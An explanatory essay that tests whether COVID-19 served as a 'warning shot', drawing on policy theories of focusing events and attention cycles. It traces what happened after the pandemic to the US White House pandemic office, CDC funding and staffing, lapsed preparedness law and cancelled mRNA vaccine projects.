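# COVID-19 as a test of whether catastrophes act as warning shots

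## Warning shots and how disasters change policy

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that doctors first identified in China in late 2019. The virus reached nearly every country within months, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency in January 2020. Governments closed schools and borders, borrowed heavily to keep households and firms afloat, and bought vaccines that did not exist when the emergency began. Millions of people died. A virus that spread as easily but killed a larger share of those it infected would have done far more damage.

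COVID-19 did great harm, but a pandemic could be worse, which makes it a candidate for the term "warning shot". A warning shot is an event that does enough harm, or causes enough alarm, to reveal a greater danger while there is still time to act on it. People who worry about large risks, from engineered pathogens to artificial intelligence, often hope that such an event will frighten governments into building protection that lasts after the fear fades, which years of expert reports have failed to do. COVID-19 is the largest recent test of that hope.

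### The scale of the event

The official death toll from COVID-19 is more than 7 million, according to Chatham House, a London policy institute. That figure includes only deaths that health authorities recorded as caused by the disease, and many countries tested few patients or registered few deaths of any kind. Demographers therefore also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes over a period minus the number expected from earlier trends. This includes people who died of undiagnosed COVID-19 and people who died of something else because hospitals were full. Deaths that the restrictions prevented, such as those from influenza, lower the total.

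WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre at the University of Washington, estimated 18.2 million for the same two years, with a range of 17.1 to 19.6 million. For the whole pandemic, Chatham House cites 19.2 to 36.3 million. Much of the disagreement comes from countries without reliable death registers, where researchers have to estimate deaths with models. But even the bottom of WHO's range is nearly twice the official toll. COVID-19 therefore did enough harm to serve as a warning, though other factors may have weakened that warning.

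### The chain from alarm to lasting protection

The hope that a disaster will act as a warning shot depends on five steps. People have to notice the event, blame it on the right cause, and generalise from it, so that they prepare for worse pathogens and not only for a repeat of the last one. Legislators then have to turn the concern into law and funding, and somebody has to maintain both after the fear has faded.

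Everyone noticed COVID-19, but the second link was weaker. Chatham House lists contested attribution, politicised expertise and fragmented blame among the reasons why governments never came to see the threat as a shared one. On the third link, *World has already forgotten the lessons of COVID* (2025), by the legal scholar Antara Haldar, argues that the arrival of vaccines let people treat the pandemic as an aberration when they should have seen it as a preview of other planetary dangers. Her opinion piece is more about economic solidarity than disease control, but it describes a general mechanism, in which a successful rescue can make the original danger look smaller than it was.

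A chain of this kind can fail even when most of its links hold. Suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold only about a third of the time. The links are probably not independent, since a disaster with an obvious cause is easier to generalise from and legislate about, so the figure is only an illustration. Still, it shows why a disappointing outcome is weak evidence that a society learned nothing.

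The remedy depends on which link between disaster and lasting policy fails. If officials never noticed a danger, better monitoring or a more visible event might be enough. If they noticed it, understood it, passed a law and then let the budget lapse, a larger disaster would probably lead to a larger law with the same weakness, and the budget process is what needs repair. Misplaced blame is worse than either failure, because a public that holds its health agencies responsible for the damage may want them to have less power next time. A society that failed only at the last link would still have the statute, the trained people and some memory of how the work was done, while one that failed at every link would have nothing to build on.

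### Windows and focusing events

Political scientists have paid most attention to how alarm leads to law. The standard account comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, many problems compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals. The politics stream contains the national mood, the balance between parties and the preferences of interest groups. A policy window is a short period when someone can join the three streams, connecting an accepted problem with a ready solution and with politicians who have a motive to adopt it.

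Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who invest time, energy and resources in a change they want, and who present it as the answer to whatever problem has just become urgent. For example, a virologist who has spent ten years asking for a national sequencing network could use an outbreak to promote it, but she has to have the plan already. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention often shifts suddenly to another subject before anyone can work through the options from scratch, and that most policy windows close unused. On this account, how much a warning shot changes policy depends heavily on work that people did before it.

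Kingdon designed his scheme to explain how a subject gets onto the government's agenda, so it is least useful for explaining the last link of the chain, although later scholars extended it to decisions, implementation and the ending of programmes. Many writers also use it loosely, as a metaphor. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis collected 3,459 English-language journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, and their coders judged that only 334 applied it.

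Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for an event that pushes a problem forward within its stream. He applied it broadly, to a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, made the term precise enough to test. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm to come, and the harm falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Birkland says "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a disaster will draw.

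COVID-19 fits this definition badly. In *During Disaster*, which Birkland co-wrote, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe that experts had expected a pandemic, that this one was not confined to one area, and that its harms unfolded over a long period. To measure its effect, they counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, and bird and swine influenza in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* from 1995 into the third quarter of 2020, and modelled how the counts changed with the number of human cases. They found a profound effect on what Congress and the press talked about, but no robust learning that officials could apply to similar hazards. Because the pandemic was still under way, the second finding is weak evidence of what governments did later.

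How suddenly a disaster arrives also affects who gets blamed. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues note that suddenness helps the officials in charge, because a disaster that nobody could have foreseen looks like bad luck rather than negligence. Officials have less of that protection when experts had predicted a pandemic for years, so political debate afterward would probably turn sooner to who was at fault. The researchers acknowledge that the line between sudden and slow disasters is blurred, since swine influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated within months and reached the policy agenda much as a sudden shock does.

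Attention does not guarantee action. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the political agenda but seldom change the law, because the issue is so contested that each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, and change came after repeated experience of the same failure. They warn against treating a new law as proof of learning, since many post-disaster laws only send more money to existing programmes without any examination of whether those programmes work.

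### Why attention fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in public concern about American domestic problems. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but most people ignore it. In the second stage, a dramatic series of events makes the public aware of the problem and alarmed by it, but also euphorically confident that society can solve it quickly. In the third, people realise how much money a solution would take and what sacrifices it would require from large groups who benefit from the status quo. In the fourth, interest declines as some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored, and a newer issue is usually taking its place. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals of interest.

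Downs was less pessimistic than readers often assume about what outlasts a burst of public enthusiasm. He claimed that the institutions and programmes a society creates during the burst "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort from then on than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency at the centre of the War on Poverty of the 1960s, which was still running in 1972. But Congress replaced the office with a successor in 1975 and abolished the successor in 1981.

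*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the claim more broadly. It coded 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, recording whether each change created a body, replaced one with another doing similar work, or abolished one without replacement. Activity did come in bursts, with a clear peak decade in almost every policy area, and it stayed higher afterwards. In five areas, including defence and welfare, it was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before it. Much of the later activity consisted of replacements. In commerce, they rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s.

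So Downs was roughly right that governments stay involved, but too hopeful about particular agencies. The study counts reorganisations, which show that officials were busy with a subject but not that the resulting bodies could do their jobs. That limit matters for pandemics, since an agency that Congress reorganises every few years would score highly whether or not it could handle one.

Pandemics also do not fit neatly into Downs's scheme. He thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and do not stay exciting. A pandemic at its height threatens almost everyone and fills the news, but the risk of the next one is harder to keep in the news because nobody is ill with it yet and there is nothing to film.

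### Panic and neglect

Global health specialists call this pattern "panic and neglect". In November 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness. The group of economists, officials and health experts was to work out how countries could pay for preparedness, meaning the standing capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), the group's report, described a cycle in which governments spend heavily on a serious outbreak and then stop funding preparedness once news coverage fades.

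The group's explanation differs from that of Downs, who thought that people lose interest when they discover how expensive a solution is. Preparedness is cheap. The group reckoned that a country with a reasonably sound health system might improve its preparedness for less than a dollar per person per year, while even conservative estimates put the losses from a pandemic at more than 1 per cent of world output. The difficulty, according to Peter Sands, who chaired the group, is that "the mark of success is that nothing happens". A health minister who prevents an epidemic has no event to point to, and she competes for funds with colleagues whose clinics and roads voters can see. If Sands is right, fear is a poor foundation for preparedness even when it is cheap.

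SARS, caused by a coronavirus related to the one behind COVID-19, spread from China to other countries in 2003, and health authorities contained it within months. The outbreak prompted a 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding WHO rules on detecting and reporting health emergencies, and led several Asian governments to rebuild their defences. An Ebola epidemic followed in West Africa in 2014. It killed 11,310 people and cost $2.2 billion in lost output in 2015 alone, according to Global Health NOW's *A New Mindset for Health Security* (2017).

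Several expert commissions then reported, and they largely agreed. One, under the US National Academies, called for about $4.5 billion a year in additional spending worldwide, or roughly 60 cents per person. WHO and donors acted on some of the advice. WHO created a programme for health emergencies, and donors launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations to pay for vaccine research. But the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017) found that most countries remained unprepared, and by the end of April that year only Tanzania, Pakistan and Eritrea had costed their national plans under WHO's new guidelines.

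The last of these warnings came in September 2019, when the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent panel convened by WHO and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk*. The report described the threat of a fast-moving, lethal respiratory pandemic and judged the world unready for one. The first known cases of COVID-19 appeared about three months later. Governments had therefore had smaller warning shots of the same kind, and detailed advice on what to do about them, before COVID-19.

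### What counts as durable

"Durable" needs a clear definition, because almost any reform looks solid on the day a president signs it. Peters and Hogwood chose to study organisations partly because organisations are tangible, with founding laws, employees and budgets. Those features suggest three questions to ask about anything a disaster leaves behind: whether it exists in law, has money and has staff. The fourth question is whether it worked when people next needed it.

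Each question can identify a failure that the others miss. An office can exist in law for years after its last employee has left. A programme can be fully staffed but funded entirely by emergency money that expires on a known date. An agency with a legal mandate, a budget and a workforce can still respond badly to the next outbreak, and this will become clear only when the outbreak happens. The legal question matters less for things such as a manufacturing technique or a laboratory's skill, which can last without a statute as long as someone pays for their use. If no emergency has yet tested a new capacity, the answer to the fourth question is unknown.

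## The White House pandemic office and US public health agencies

The United States is a good place to apply those four questions because Congress responded to COVID-19 by creating a new institution by law. The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) opened in the summer of 2023, led by a retired general and with a long list of statutory duties. By the summer of 2025 all its staff had left, although the law that created it was still in force.

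### A unit that presidents could dissolve

In a serious outbreak, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks infections, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves tests and vaccines, and the Department of Agriculture deals with any sick livestock. These agencies have different bosses and often disagree, so somebody in the White House usually has to coordinate them. After the West African Ebola epidemic, the Obama administration gave that job to a biosecurity unit on the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security and foreign policy. The first Trump administration dissolved the unit in 2018, and the Biden administration restored it in 2021.

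Presidents could do this because no law required the unit to exist. Sekar (2023) notes in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that earlier White House posts for biodefence and pandemics were all at the president's discretion. Nobody can know whether the NSC unit would have made much difference in early 2020, but its absence gave legislators an obvious gap to fill. They wanted OPPR to turn the pandemic's temporary "czar" roles into a permanent one, according to CBS News' *Trump taps Gerald Parker to be new head of pandemic office*.

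### What Congress required

Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, championed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a large spending package. Their committee claimed that the bill drew on 41 other bills and the ideas of 35 senators. This roughly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, because many proposals were already waiting when Congress had to pass a spending bill.

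The provisions on OPPR, now in the U.S. Code under *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, are mostly about coordination. The president appoints a director, who becomes the president's principal adviser on pandemics and other biological threats. The director must give strategic direction to federal departments, oversee their work on medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment), and lead a working group of health, defence, homeland security and budget officials. The director must also appoint a liaison to industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious outbreak. The provisions also require a public outlook on coming threats, revised at least every five years, and a review of preparedness for the president and Congress every two years.

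The office was slow to start. In April 2023 it was still unclear who would run it or when it would open, according to The Hill's *New US pandemic office set to launch*. In July the White House announced that Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general who was then running the NSC's biosecurity unit, would take over on 7 August, about three months after the federal public health emergency ended. In the announcement, carried in HS Today's *White House Stands Up Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* (2023), the White House promised "a permanent office".

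### From more than 20 staff to none

Nikki Romanik, who was Friedrichs's deputy, wrote in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* (August 2025) that the office grew to more than 20 people and led the domestic response to mpox, Marburg virus disease and bird flu. Her team also mapped federal spending on medical countermeasures to find out what the country had and lacked. Romanik was defending her own record, so her account is better evidence of what the office did than of how well it performed.

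Donald Trump had raised the possibility of closing OPPR during his 2024 campaign, and some of his advisers wanted to move its work into the NSC. There was a reasonable case for the move, since the two White House teams did overlapping work. In February 2025, CBS News and other outlets reported that Gerald Parker, a veterinarian and former senior health official, would lead OPPR, but according to Romanik, he took the NSC post instead. The new administration inherited six OPPR employees, all of whom had left by the end of June. After Parker resigned in July, both teams were empty.

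Both were still vacant in June 2026, when The Straits Times' *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* described the effect of the administration's policies. In July, with Ebola spreading in central Africa, the White House appointed Sara Brenner, a former deputy head of the FDA, to run OPPR and Rachel Idowu to be the NSC's director of bioresponse. The New Republic's *Trump’s Pandemic Preparedness Team Is Just One Person* said Brenner was OPPR's only employee. SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026), an item in a news digest for environmental journalists, reported that the office had two employees, down from 15 in 2024. Byron Cohen, a former adviser to the office, called Brenner and Idowu "very experienced, capable people" but said they needed a full staff.

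*Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a tracker run by the health policy research organisation KFF, still listed Brenner as director of OPPR in November 2026. On 30 November the administration made her acting commissioner of the FDA. CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* mentions no successor at OPPR, so the office, which depended on one person, may be empty again.

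### Why the law did not keep the office staffed

Romanik argues that the administration broke a legal obligation to maintain the office. Her case is good for the director, since under the statute a director "shall" head the office, but weaker for the rest of the staff. The director "may" appoint "not more than 25" employees, so Congress set a maximum but no minimum. Congress also set no deadline for filling a vacancy and named no official to take over in the meantime. Without a director, nobody is responsible for carrying out the other duties. The second of the reviews required every two years was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had been without staff for a year.

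Funding was another weakness. Sekar explains that the PREVENT Pandemics Act authorised programmes but appropriated no money, and that some of the older programmes it covered had gone unfunded for years. In an extreme case, the Public Health Emergency Fund, a reserve for the health secretary to use in emergencies, held $56,500 in July 2023. The Act let the secretary use the fund for more purposes but added no money to it.

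Even a stricter law would have needed someone to enforce it. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, requested the office's plans and meeting records, but a records request cannot compel an appointment. It is also hard to see who could have sued, because an empty advisory office does no measurable harm to any particular person. The director's main function is to advise the president, and Congress cannot make a president want that advice.

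Senate confirmation might not have protected the White House pandemic office, since it did not protect the director of CDC. The PREVENT Pandemics Act made the director subject to confirmation from January 2025. Goodman and Cancryn (2026) report in *White House isn't ready to nominate a new CDC director* that the White House withdrew its first nominee when it became clear that he lacked the votes. The Senate confirmed the second, Susan Monarez, but Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. fired her in August 2025. She later testified that she had lasted 29 days and that he dismissed her for refusing to rubber-stamp changes to vaccine policy.

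Senators had used the confirmation process to stop one candidate for director, but confirming the next candidate did not keep that person in the job. Acting directors followed. Federal law limits acting service to 210 days, and that period ran out in March 2026. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) then announced that Jay Bhattacharya, who was also running the National Institutes of Health, would keep performing the duties a director can delegate, possibly without the title. The department considered this legal. By November, KFF's tracker listed Erica Schwartz as director.

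### The COVID-era grants

While the White House office was emptying, HHS also tried to take back states' pandemic funding. In late March 2025 it announced that it would withdraw about $11.4 billion in grants administered by CDC, along with about $1 billion for mental health and addiction services. The department argued, correctly, that the pandemic was over. Congress had provided the money as emergency funding, but states were using much of it for work that continues between emergencies. McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman (2026), in *Ready or Not*, a preparedness review for the nonprofit Trust for America's Health, trace about $8.9 billion of the total to one CDC programme that supported disease surveillance and laboratories.

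States sued, and judges blocked the terminations for the plaintiff states and the District of Columbia. The litigation was still unresolved at the end of 2025. Because the orders covered only the plaintiffs, a laboratory's chance of keeping its grant depended partly on whether its state had joined a lawsuit. The $11.4 billion figure is the amount that HHS announced it would withdraw. *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky 2026) treats it as money that states and localities have lost, but because of the orders the true loss is probably smaller.

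The grants were better protected than OPPR because states had written awards, a loss they could measure in dollars, and attorneys general to argue for them. But a court order could not remove the uncertainty about funding. Puthiery Va, who runs Maine's public health agency, told McKillop and colleagues that this uncertainty was her biggest concern, and cited the temporary withdrawal of COVID-era money as an example.

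### A level budget and a smaller workforce

Congress did more to protect the agencies' regular budgets. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the president proposed cutting CDC's funding by about half. The spending law he signed on 3 February 2026 kept the agency's funding at roughly $9.1 billion, about the same as the year before, and left out his proposed reorganisation of the public health agencies. The law also included $735 million for CDC's preparedness agreements with states and localities, and $1.1 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which pays companies to develop medical countermeasures. Six years after the pandemic began, a Congress controlled by the president's own party rejected most of the cuts he wanted, which is evidence against the simplest version of the panic-and-neglect account.

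By May 2026, CDC had about 3,600 fewer staff than at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, a fall of roughly 28 per cent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026). The union for CDC's Atlanta employees estimates the loss at about 3,000 people, or about a quarter of the staff. The agency cut about 2,400 workers in April 2025, and Kennedy dismissed more than 1,000 others in October, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Jr.'s CDC Turns to Unpaid Airport Volunteers for Ebola Screening* (2026). CDC later reinstated some of the dismissed staff, a process McKillop and colleagues call partial and chaotic.

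Trust for America's Health concludes that "a funded program on paper is not necessarily a fully functioning program in practice". CDC does much of its work through grants to state and local health departments, and its staff review the applications, release the money and answer county laboratories' technical questions. If those employees leave, the work slows down even if Congress has fully funded it. Uncertainty about funding also makes local officials more cautious. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, said that health departments no longer trust a line in a funding document to stay there. An official who expects a grant to disappear is unlikely to use it to hire a permanent laboratory scientist.

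Trust for America's Health campaigns for larger public health budgets, including at least $11.58 billion for CDC in 2027, so it has an interest in describing the system as weak. This particular finding is more credible because it implies that more money would not be enough. A 28 per cent fall in staff need not mean an equal fall in the ability to handle outbreaks. The administration says it is returning CDC to its original mission of fighting infectious disease, and cuts confined to other work might have left the agency's pandemic defences intact. But the October dismissals removed the whole director's office of CDC's centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases, and in November 2026 KFF's tracker still listed no head for the influenza division.

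The president's 2027 budget also proposes cuts, though less severe ones. It would reduce spending on the functions of CDC and a sister agency for toxic substances by about $2.86 billion, or 31 per cent. Support for state and local preparedness would fall substantially, while some disease surveillance, data systems and immunisation programmes would keep their funding or receive more. Congress had not enacted the proposal when Trust for America's Health analysed it in September 2026. The group warned that staff departures, hiring limits and delayed grants could keep weakening the system even if Congress rejected the cuts again.

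### The lapse of the preparedness act

Congress passed the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in 2006, after the anthrax attacks of 2001 exposed weaknesses in public health. The Act created a senior preparedness post at HHS. Its most recent renewal, in 2019, left many provisions with expiry dates in 2023. Congress treated the PREVENT Pandemics Act as a separate effort and, with some exceptions, did not use it to change those dates. Committees in both chambers considered renewal bills in the summer of 2023, but Congress passed none before the provisions expired that autumn. Party leaders put a renewal into a spending package in December 2024 and then dropped it.

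Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires. The 2026 spending law gave $3.7 billion to the preparedness agency within HHS, including $1 billion for the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies and $307 million to prepare hospitals. Older programmes with lapsed provisions therefore had billions of dollars, while OPPR had no employees despite being permanent in law. One reason may be that the older programmes have recipients all over the country. CDC distributes its preparedness money by formula to 62 jurisdictions, including every state, so every senator has constituents who would notice a cut. The main harm from the lapse is probably that Congress lost a regular occasion to review whether the programmes work and change the ones that do not.

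### The White House's denial

The White House disputes that the country's capacity has fallen. In June 2026 its spokesman Kush Desai cited the American response to Ebola in central Africa, in which the government had sent money and supplies, flown US citizens out of the region and restricted travel from it. Lawrence Gostin, a global health lawyer at Georgetown University, told The Straits Times that the country was much less prepared than it had been during COVID-19, when it had not performed well.

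The evidence supports Desai on money and speed. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that US funding for the response was comparable to that in earlier Ebola outbreaks, or came even faster. The Spokesman-Review's *CDC to escalate Ebola response after WHO declares emergency* reported that CDC learned of the Congo outbreak on 14 May 2026 and had activated its emergency centre by 17 May. Enhanced screening began at Washington's Dulles airport on 20 May.

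The evidence on staffing is less clear. CDC claimed to have more than 30 people already in each of the two affected countries. Truthout's *As Ebola Virus Spreads, We See the Terrifying Effects of Trump Dismantling* carried an estimate from Friends of USAID that CDC had one person on the ground in Congo, compared with more than 30 experts during the 2018 outbreak. Friends of USAID consists mainly of former staff of the foreign aid agency that the administration dismantled. Both figures come from interested parties, and they may count different things, since a country office employs people who do not work on Ebola. CDC's appeal in late May for employees to volunteer as airport screeners is weak evidence of decline, because it gave priority to a standing pool of staff designated for such deployments.

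Ebola is also a narrow test. Infected people transmit the virus when they have symptoms, and CDC judged the risk to the United States to be low. Nobody had to organise mass testing, share out scarce vaccines among the states or settle months of disputes between departments, which is the kind of work Congress gave to OPPR. The response therefore shows that the government could still act quickly abroad, but not that its overall capacity was undiminished after CDC had lost more than a quarter of its staff and the White House had gone a year without a pandemic office. KFF judged that the restructuring had changed how the response was organised, "with unknown consequences". In a small example of panic and neglect, the White House filled its pandemic posts in July, more than six weeks after WHO had declared an emergency.

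### The four questions applied

| | Exists in law | Has money | Has staff | Worked when next needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC biosecurity unit | No | At the president's discretion | None from July 2025; a director of bioresponse from July 2026 | Absent when COVID-19 and the 2026 Ebola outbreak began |
| OPPR | Yes | None in its founding Act | More than 20 at its peak, none by mid-2025, one or two in July 2026 | Active on bird flu and mpox; absent when Ebola began |
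| COVID-era state grants | Yes, as temporary funding | Partly protected by court orders | Uncertain | Not comparable across states |
| CDC | Yes | About $9.1 billion, level with 2025 | Down about 28 per cent | Quick on Ebola; untested in a new pandemic |
| Preparedness act programmes | Many provisions expired in 2023 | $3.7 billion for the HHS preparedness agency | Cut in 2025 | Untested in a new pandemic |

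Staffing was the weakest point in both OPPR and CDC, and the one the executive branch could change without a vote in Congress. Someone who looked only at the statutes and the 2026 budget would have concluded that most of the federal response to COVID-19 had survived.

The surviving law has some value because the White House could appoint Brenner in July 2026 without asking Congress to create a post for her, and a later president could hire 25 people under the same authority. Hiring takes time, though. The Biden administration supported OPPR and still needed more than seven months after Congress created it to put a director in place.

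## mRNA vaccines and biodefence research in the United States

OPPR was new, and few people outside government had a reason to defend it. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines were in a much stronger position. They reached the public within a year of the first reports of COVID-19, probably saved millions of lives, and earned their manufacturers tens of billions of dollars. Donald Trump once called them a "modern-day miracle", according to The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025). But their success in one crisis was not enough to protect work on them for the next. In 2025 Trump's second administration cancelled a large contract for an mRNA vaccine against bird flu, then began winding down the other mRNA vaccine projects at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA).

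### From genetic sequence to dose

Most influenza vaccines begin with live virus. Manufacturers obtain a strain that grows well in chicken eggs, inject it into huge numbers of fertilised eggs, let it multiply, and then harvest, kill and purify it. The process takes months, and longer if a new strain grows poorly. A whole-virus vaccine contains the entire killed virus, while other kinds contain only pieces of it.

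Cells make proteins by reading mRNA, and an mRNA vaccine gives them mRNA for a viral protein instead of the virus itself. Once a laboratory has published a virus's genetic sequence, designers choose a protein that the immune system can recognise, such as the coronavirus spike, and write an mRNA sequence that codes for it. The manufacturer makes a DNA template of that sequence, and enzymes in a tank copy the template into large quantities of mRNA. Workers purify the mRNA and enclose it in tiny droplets of fat, which protect it and help it enter cells. After the injection, the recipient's cells make the viral protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to attack it.

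The recipient's body therefore does the work that eggs do in the older method. To make a vaccine against a different virus, the manufacturer changes the sequence and keeps most of the equipment and process. According to KIVI, an Idaho television station, designers can write a new sequence in hours or days, whereas a traditional flu vaccine takes months to develop. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because the sequence is only a design and the flu vaccine is a finished product. Scientists still have to recruit volunteers and test whether the vaccine protects them, and mRNA does little to speed that up.

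### What speed was worth

Scientists in China released the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna's first trial volunteer received a dose in mid-March. The first dose outside a trial followed on 8 December (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*), 332 days after the genome's release. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time.

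Operation Warp Speed helped shorten this later stage. The US government launched it in 2020 as a partnership between HHS and the Department of Defense, and mRNA was one of several vaccine technologies it funded, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *US Gov't Winding Down Funding for mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). Companies normally wait for trial results before manufacturing at scale. The government paid some to start earlier, taking on the risk that the doses would have to be thrown away.

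Watson and colleagues estimated from officially reported COVID-19 deaths that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Estimates based on excess deaths come to almost 20 million. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* credits the higher figure to mRNA vaccines, but that figure covers all COVID-19 vaccines, including those made by older methods.

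An earlier vaccine would have saved more people. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) estimated the effect this would have had in 2020. They fitted a standard epidemic model, which moves people between susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered groups, to estimated excess deaths in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. From this they estimated how easily the virus would have spread in each place over time if nobody had been immune. They then reran the epidemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 100 days after the genome's release and 232 days earlier than in reality, and proceeding at its historical pace.

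The result depends on what governments would have done with their restrictions once people had vaccines. The table gives estimated deaths averted by the end of 2021.

| Restrictions | Vaccination from day 100 | The same, with more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
|---|---|---|
| As they were in reality | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Eased gradually once enough people are vaccinated, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
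| Ended within two months once enough people are vaccinated | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

The first figure is 57 per cent of the excess deaths in the period. About 4.8 million of the 8.33 million deaths averted would have been in lower-middle-income countries, where many people had no vaccine when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. Another 1.33 million would have been in rich countries. In the last row, with the early vaccine alone, governments would also have imposed restrictions for an average of 70 fewer days per country.

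Barnsley and colleagues acknowledge that people might have taken fewer precautions if they had known a vaccine was close, and that variants able to evade immunity might have evolved sooner. CEPI funded the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom in designing it. The model estimates the benefit of having any effective vaccine on day 100, but does not assess whether anyone could have tested and made one by then. Even a tenth of the estimated benefit would be more than 800,000 lives saved in a single pandemic, which is a strong argument for paying to keep the fastest available method ready.

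### The bird flu contract

BARDA was funding mRNA vaccine development before the change of government. In July 2024, while H5N1 bird flu was spreading among American dairy cattle, HHS gave Moderna $176 million to develop an mRNA vaccine against it. The country's existing capacity to make pandemic flu vaccine relied on an older technology, according to CIDRAP's *HHS awards Moderna $176 million to develop mRNA H5 avian flu vaccine* (2024), and the agreement included options that let the government move money quickly to mRNA vaccines against other threats. In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, HHS added about $590 million. Fortune (2025) put the total at $766 million.

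The new administration soon announced that it was re-evaluating the contract. Kennedy, the new health secretary, had called the COVID-19 shots "the deadliest vaccine ever made" in 2021, according to Fierce Biotech's *HHS axes Moderna's $590M pandemic bird flu vaccine contract*. On 28 May 2025, Moderna (2025) announced that HHS would terminate both the award for late-stage development and the government's right to buy the vaccine.

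Moderna published interim results from its trial of about 300 healthy adults on the same day. Before vaccination, 2.1 per cent of participants had antibodies at a level that scientists associate with protection against influenza. Three weeks after the second dose, 97.8 per cent did. A trial of that size cannot show whether the vaccine prevents illness, and nobody can test that directly while human cases are rare. But the results were about as good as an early trial could produce, so vaccine failure does not explain why HHS cancelled the award.

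### The 22 projects

On 5 August 2025 HHS announced that BARDA would wind down its mRNA vaccine development, which affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. HHS terminated contracts with Emory University and Tiba Biotech, removed the mRNA work from several others, and rejected proposals from Pfizer, Sanofi and others that it had not yet funded, though journalists often describe all 22 projects as cancelled contracts. Some of the $500 million was money that companies had only hoped to receive. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists a second Moderna bird flu vaccine, a joint project with the University of Texas Medical Branch, among the cancellations.

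HHS let a few late-stage contracts finish and did not change its mRNA work outside BARDA. Its decision to start no new mRNA projects at BARDA probably matters more than the money involved, because it closed the main federal route for turning a promising mRNA design into a vaccine the government could buy. Jerome Adams, who was surgeon general in Trump's first term, said the move was "going to cost lives", according to BioPharm International (2025).

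### Kennedy's scientific case

Kennedy's stated reason was that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu". He was partly right. Many vaccinated people caught COVID-19, and protection against infection faded faster than protection against severe disease. But the main purpose of a pandemic vaccine is to keep people alive, and the COVID-19 vaccines did that. Older flu vaccines also do poorly by Kennedy's standard. They are typically less than 50 per cent effective at preventing infection in a given year, according to CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval*.

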